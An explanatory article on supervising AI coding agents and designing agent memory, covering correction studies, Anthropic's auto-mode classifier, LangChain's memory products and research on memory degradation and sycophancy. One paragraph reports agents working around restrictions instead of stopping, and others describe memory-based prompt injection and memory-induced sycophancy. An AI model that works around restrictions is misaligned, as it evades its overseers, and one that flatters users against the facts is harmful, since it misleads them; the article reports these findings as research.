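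Most corrections come after the agent has finished a turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they corrected its work, rejected it or reported that something had failed. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. These developers were early adopters, and an LLM classified their responses, so the exact figures may not hold for other users.

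The same data suggests that code is less secure when people supervise agents lightly. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, Baumann and colleagues found about 3.8 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line as in code that people wrote alone, and 3.2 times as many as in code that people and agents wrote together. The projects may have differed in other ways, so supervision doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap.

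A person's first correction may matter most. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined 7,581 pull requests by GitHub's coding agent and found no human intervention in 58% of them. After a person's first intervention, the agent's next run was about 21 steps and eight minutes shorter. Later interventions made little difference. The first correction may resolve the main misunderstanding, or there may just be less work left by then.

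Anthropic has responded to careless approval by asking users for permission less often. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action, lets safe ones through and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Many users had already stopped reviewing actions, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

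Besides making honest mistakes, an agent may work around a restriction instead of stopping, which is another reason to supervise it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did this.

In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. These requests resemble the review and question patterns in Chase's email assistant. A developer can code the first check as a fixed rule, but the second depends on the LLM detecting that the instructions are unclear.

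## What should an agent remember?

An LLM keeps nothing from one call to the next. If a user corrects an agent today, it will make the same mistake tomorrow unless software saves the correction and puts it back into the context window. In *What's next for AI agents ft. LangChain's Harrison Chase*, Chase demonstrated how an agent can use saved information to do a task correctly and to know the user.

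Chase used an assistant that writes tweets to demonstrate what he called "procedural memory", or remembering the correct way to do a task. The user corrected the assistant's style in ordinary language and then clicked a thumbs-up. On the next visit, the assistant used that style from the start, and the user refined it further. By the third visit, the assistant had kept every change.

Chase showed a journal app as an example of remembering facts about the user. He mentioned going to a cooking class, and the app remembered that he liked Italian food. Chase said such facts might not make an agent's work more correct but could make it more personal. LangChain had picked a journal because people reveal more about themselves there than in ordinary chat, which is full of greetings. The app seems to have inferred his taste from a single event, so such a memory could easily be wrong.

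### Three types of memory

In his October 2024 post, Chase described three kinds of memory instead of two. He took the three from a framework called CoALA. Sumers, Yao and colleagues, who introduced CoALA in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), had adapted them from Soar, an older design for AI programs that drew on theories of human memory. The last column of the table shows what the tweet assistant might have stored if its user had asked for no hashtags.

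| Type | What it holds | How developers usually build it | In the tweet assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | How the agent works: the LLM's weights and the agent's code, including its prompts | The agent edits its own instructions | "Never use hashtags" |
| Semantic | Facts about the world or the user | An LLM extracts facts from conversations, and software adds them to later prompts | "The user dislikes hashtags" |
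| Episodic | Records of what the agent did before | Software saves past examples and adds them to later prompts | The tweets that the user approved |

Any of these could produce the behaviour in the demonstration, and Chase didn't say which one the assistant used. If it rewrote its instructions, "procedural" was the right word. But the thumbs-up fits episodic memory better, because his later post describes saving an interaction the user marked as good and recalling it later. The choice matters because an instruction applies to every later tweet, while a saved tweet mostly helps with similar ones.

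The type of memory also affects how much damage an error can do. Sumers and colleagues warn that writing to procedural memory is "significantly riskier" than writing to the other types, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. A wrong instruction there can affect every task the agent does, whereas a wrong belief about Italian food leads to a bad restaurant suggestion.

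*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises CoALA for naming facts and experiences separately but giving them the same rules for updating and forgetting. A fact should last until newer evidence replaces it, whereas most experiences should fade.

### Before the reply or in the background

An agent can save a memory before it replies, which Chase calls "in the hot path", or a separate process can save it during or after the conversation.

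If a user tells a tweet-writing agent "no hashtags", an agent that updates its memory in the hot path calls a tool to store the rule before it answers. The user waits a little longer, but the rule is ready for the next conversation. The developer also has to mix instructions about memory with instructions about tweets. A background process avoids the wait and keeps memory separate from tweet writing. But if the user opens a new chat a minute later, the rule may not be stored yet, and the developer has to decide when the process should run. ChatGPT used the hot path when Chase wrote his post.

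### LangChain's memory products

LangGraph's checkpoints already kept the state of a single conversation. In October 2024 LangChain added a store that lets an agent save, fetch and search documents across conversations. *Launching Long-Term Memory Support in LangGraph* (LangChain, 2024) says the company kept the store simple because it had found "no universally perfect solution for AI memory".

LangMem, a library released in 2025, added ready-made tools for extracting facts and rewriting prompts, but had none for episodic memory at launch. It supports both ways of saving, according to its PyPI download page, *LangMem*.

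The examples in LangChain's *LangMem SDK for agent long-term memory* inadvertently show two problems. In one example, the library stores the fact that Alice manages a machine-learning team. When it processes the news that Bob now leads the team, it adds a new memory and leaves the old one unchanged, so the team seems to have two managers. In the other example, a user complains that an answer about Mars left out its moons. The library turns this into general advice on explaining astronomy that doesn't mention moons.

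Agent Builder, a product for people who don't write code, followed in January 2026. It represents memory as a set of files. *How we built Agent Builder's memory system* (Chase, 2026) explains that LLMs are already good at working with files, so the agent needs no special memory tools. One file holds the agent's main instructions. Others hold its list of tools, guides to particular tasks and reference material, such as the job descriptions that LangChain's recruiting agent keeps up to date.

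His example is an agent that starts with the instruction "Summarize meeting notes." In the first week, the user asks for bullet points instead of paragraphs, and the agent adds this to its instructions. The next week it uses bullet points without a reminder, and the user asks for a separate list of action items. After three months, the instructions cover several kinds of meeting and the people who attend them. The example is similar to the tweet demonstration, but here the memory is clearly procedural.

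LangChain left episodic memory out of Agent Builder because it thought this type less important than the other two for these agents. Chase gave no fuller reason. The choice fits poorly with his 2024 advice that saved examples suit tasks with a correct method that the agent has used before, because Agent Builder's agents repeat the same task. He planned to add episodic memory later by letting agents read their past conversations as files.

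The agents were good at adding rules but bad at generalising. Chase's email assistant began listing individual vendors whose sales emails it should ignore, when one rule against all unsolicited sales emails would have been enough. He hoped that a background process, running perhaps once a day, would catch such cases.

By default, the user had to approve every change to memory. This was mainly a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them. If the agent saved those instructions, they could affect every later session. The defence is less effective when the user doesn't check each request carefully.

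### Who controls the memory?

In April 2026, Chase argued that memory is part of the harness. He built on a post by Sarah Wooders, chief technology officer of Letta, which makes a harness designed around memory. She wrote that plugging memory into a harness is like trying "to plug driving into a car". A separate memory service can't control how instruction files are presented to the LLM, what is kept when a long conversation has to be shortened, or whether the agent can change its own instructions, because the harness determines all three.

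Chase concluded that companies using a closed harness give up control of their agents' memory, and he described three degrees of lock-in:

- **Mild.** The model provider stores the conversation on its servers, so the company can't continue it with another provider's model.
- **Bad.** A closed harness may leave files on the company's own machines, but nobody outside knows how another harness should use them.
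- **Worst.** The harness and its long-term memory both run on the provider's servers, and the company may not be able to see the memories at all. Chase's example was Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents.

Chase illustrated the value of memory with his own email assistant, which had been learning his preferences for months when it was accidentally deleted. He made a new one from the same template, but it was much worse, and he had to teach it his preferences and tone again. The assistant ran on LangChain's own platform, so a closed harness didn't cause the loss, and a backup would have prevented it.

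Moving memory out of an open harness may also be difficult. If memory depends on the harness as heavily as Wooders and Chase say, the same files may work differently in another harness.

One argument for a separate service is that many people use several harnesses. In *Your agent harness owns context, not truth*, markmhendrickson describes using Cursor, Claude Code, ChatGPT and custom scripts, each of which remembers different things. On this view, the harness should manage what the LLM reads during a session, but lasting facts belong in a store that every harness can use. Some harnesses can run scripts automatically, such as when a session starts, so they can save and fetch facts without relying on the LLM to choose to do so. markmhendrickson is building such a store and so, like Chase, has a product to promote.

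Chase conceded that separate memory systems might make sense once developers had worked out good practices, "but not at this point in time". Using a separate service also makes developers rely on its provider. Weaviate's *Add Long-Term Memory to a Chat App* carries a notice that the company is closing its memory service, Engram, and that existing projects will work only until 31 December 2026. Whichever design a company chooses, it needs a way to export its memories in a format other software can read.

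### Does memory improve the work?

Chase's evidence is one anecdote about his assistant. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) reports a controlled test of memory on tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In a typical case, a customer agrees to a partial refund in one session and renegotiates the amount in a second. In a later session, the agent has to pay the latest amount, which it can find only in its memory.

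Without memory, agents in the main pilot completed none of these tasks. On the easiest tasks, where the fact never changed, memory raised success to between 55% and 100%. Because the tasks were designed so that agents without memory would fail, the result shows that agents can use memory but not how often real work depends on it.

The choice of method mattered more when facts changed. One method searched saved conversations for text with a similar meaning, so it could return the old and new refunds together without showing which was current. Its success rate ranged from 30% to 95% across three models and the three kinds of work. A store that overwrote old facts scored 70–100%, and a summary that an LLM rewrote after every session scored 80–100%. In the pilot, the search found the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. LangMem's example with Alice and Bob has the same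 weakness.

Some failures had little to do with memory. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes quoted the right refund but asked for a supervisor's approval, because the customer's word was the only evidence for the new amount. A real company might prefer that the agent ask for approval in such cases.

Frequent rewriting can also do harm. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it could already solve without memory, and had it write general lessons from them. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it could solve only about half the puzzles after ten rounds. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the loss. Mishra and Mishra's summaries probably didn't degrade this way because each covered only a few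 sessions and had to preserve specific facts, not general lessons.

Zhang and colleagues also let a coding agent manage its own memory over 400 steps, using four different models. All four improved at first and then got worse:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
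| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Keeping records of past attempts without rewriting them was competitive with the rewriting methods tested. In one experiment, agents that could keep the original records were twice as accurate as agents that had to turn everything into lessons. Those records are episodic memory, the type that Agent Builder left out. Chase's planned daily background process could cause the same gradual damage unless it kept the original conversations.

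Other results are mixed. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark on which putting recent history straight into the context window beat several purpose-built memory systems. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) reports that its own memory method consistently beat having no memory when several agents worked together, but that other memory designs were more likely to get worse over time.

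### Do personal facts make answers worse?

Chase expected personal facts to make an agent more personal, but not necessarily more correct. They can also make it less correct, partly because LLMs use them when they're irrelevant. In one test from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, a 2026 benchmark, people correctly ignored irrelevant memories 86% of the time. LLMs did so only 6–38% of the time, even when told to judge whether each memory applied. For example, when a user wanted a gift for a cat, stored preferences for "reunion" and "lively" pushed a model towards party ideas.

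Personal memories can also make a model too agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students. They then asked models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

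Without any personal context, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were sycophantic. A short memory profile of the student raised this by 45 percentage points, while the full conversations raised it by only 12. The profile added 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, also far more than the full conversations did. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the full conversations.

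Memory can also change answers to questions that have a right answer. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes models repeating a user's earlier mistakes as fact, and *PersistBench* (2026) includes cases in which a model defers to a user's claimed expertise. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer for one that matched the user's mistaken belief. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, compared with 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2% when it used the commercial memory services Zep, MemOS and Mem0, respectively. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

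The conversations were artificial and built around mistaken users, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The effect probably occurs because the services save short statements of what the user believes and often drop the assistant's correction. It mostly disappeared when the user admitted the mistake. Accurate memories influenced answers just as strongly, and often led a model to correct an answer it had first got wrong.

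Bensal and colleagues then replaced Mem0's extracted facts with summaries that covered both sides of the conversation. The rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the score on a separate test of recall rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. But the method had no way to reconcile new information with old, so the researchers expect it to get worse as conversations accumulate.
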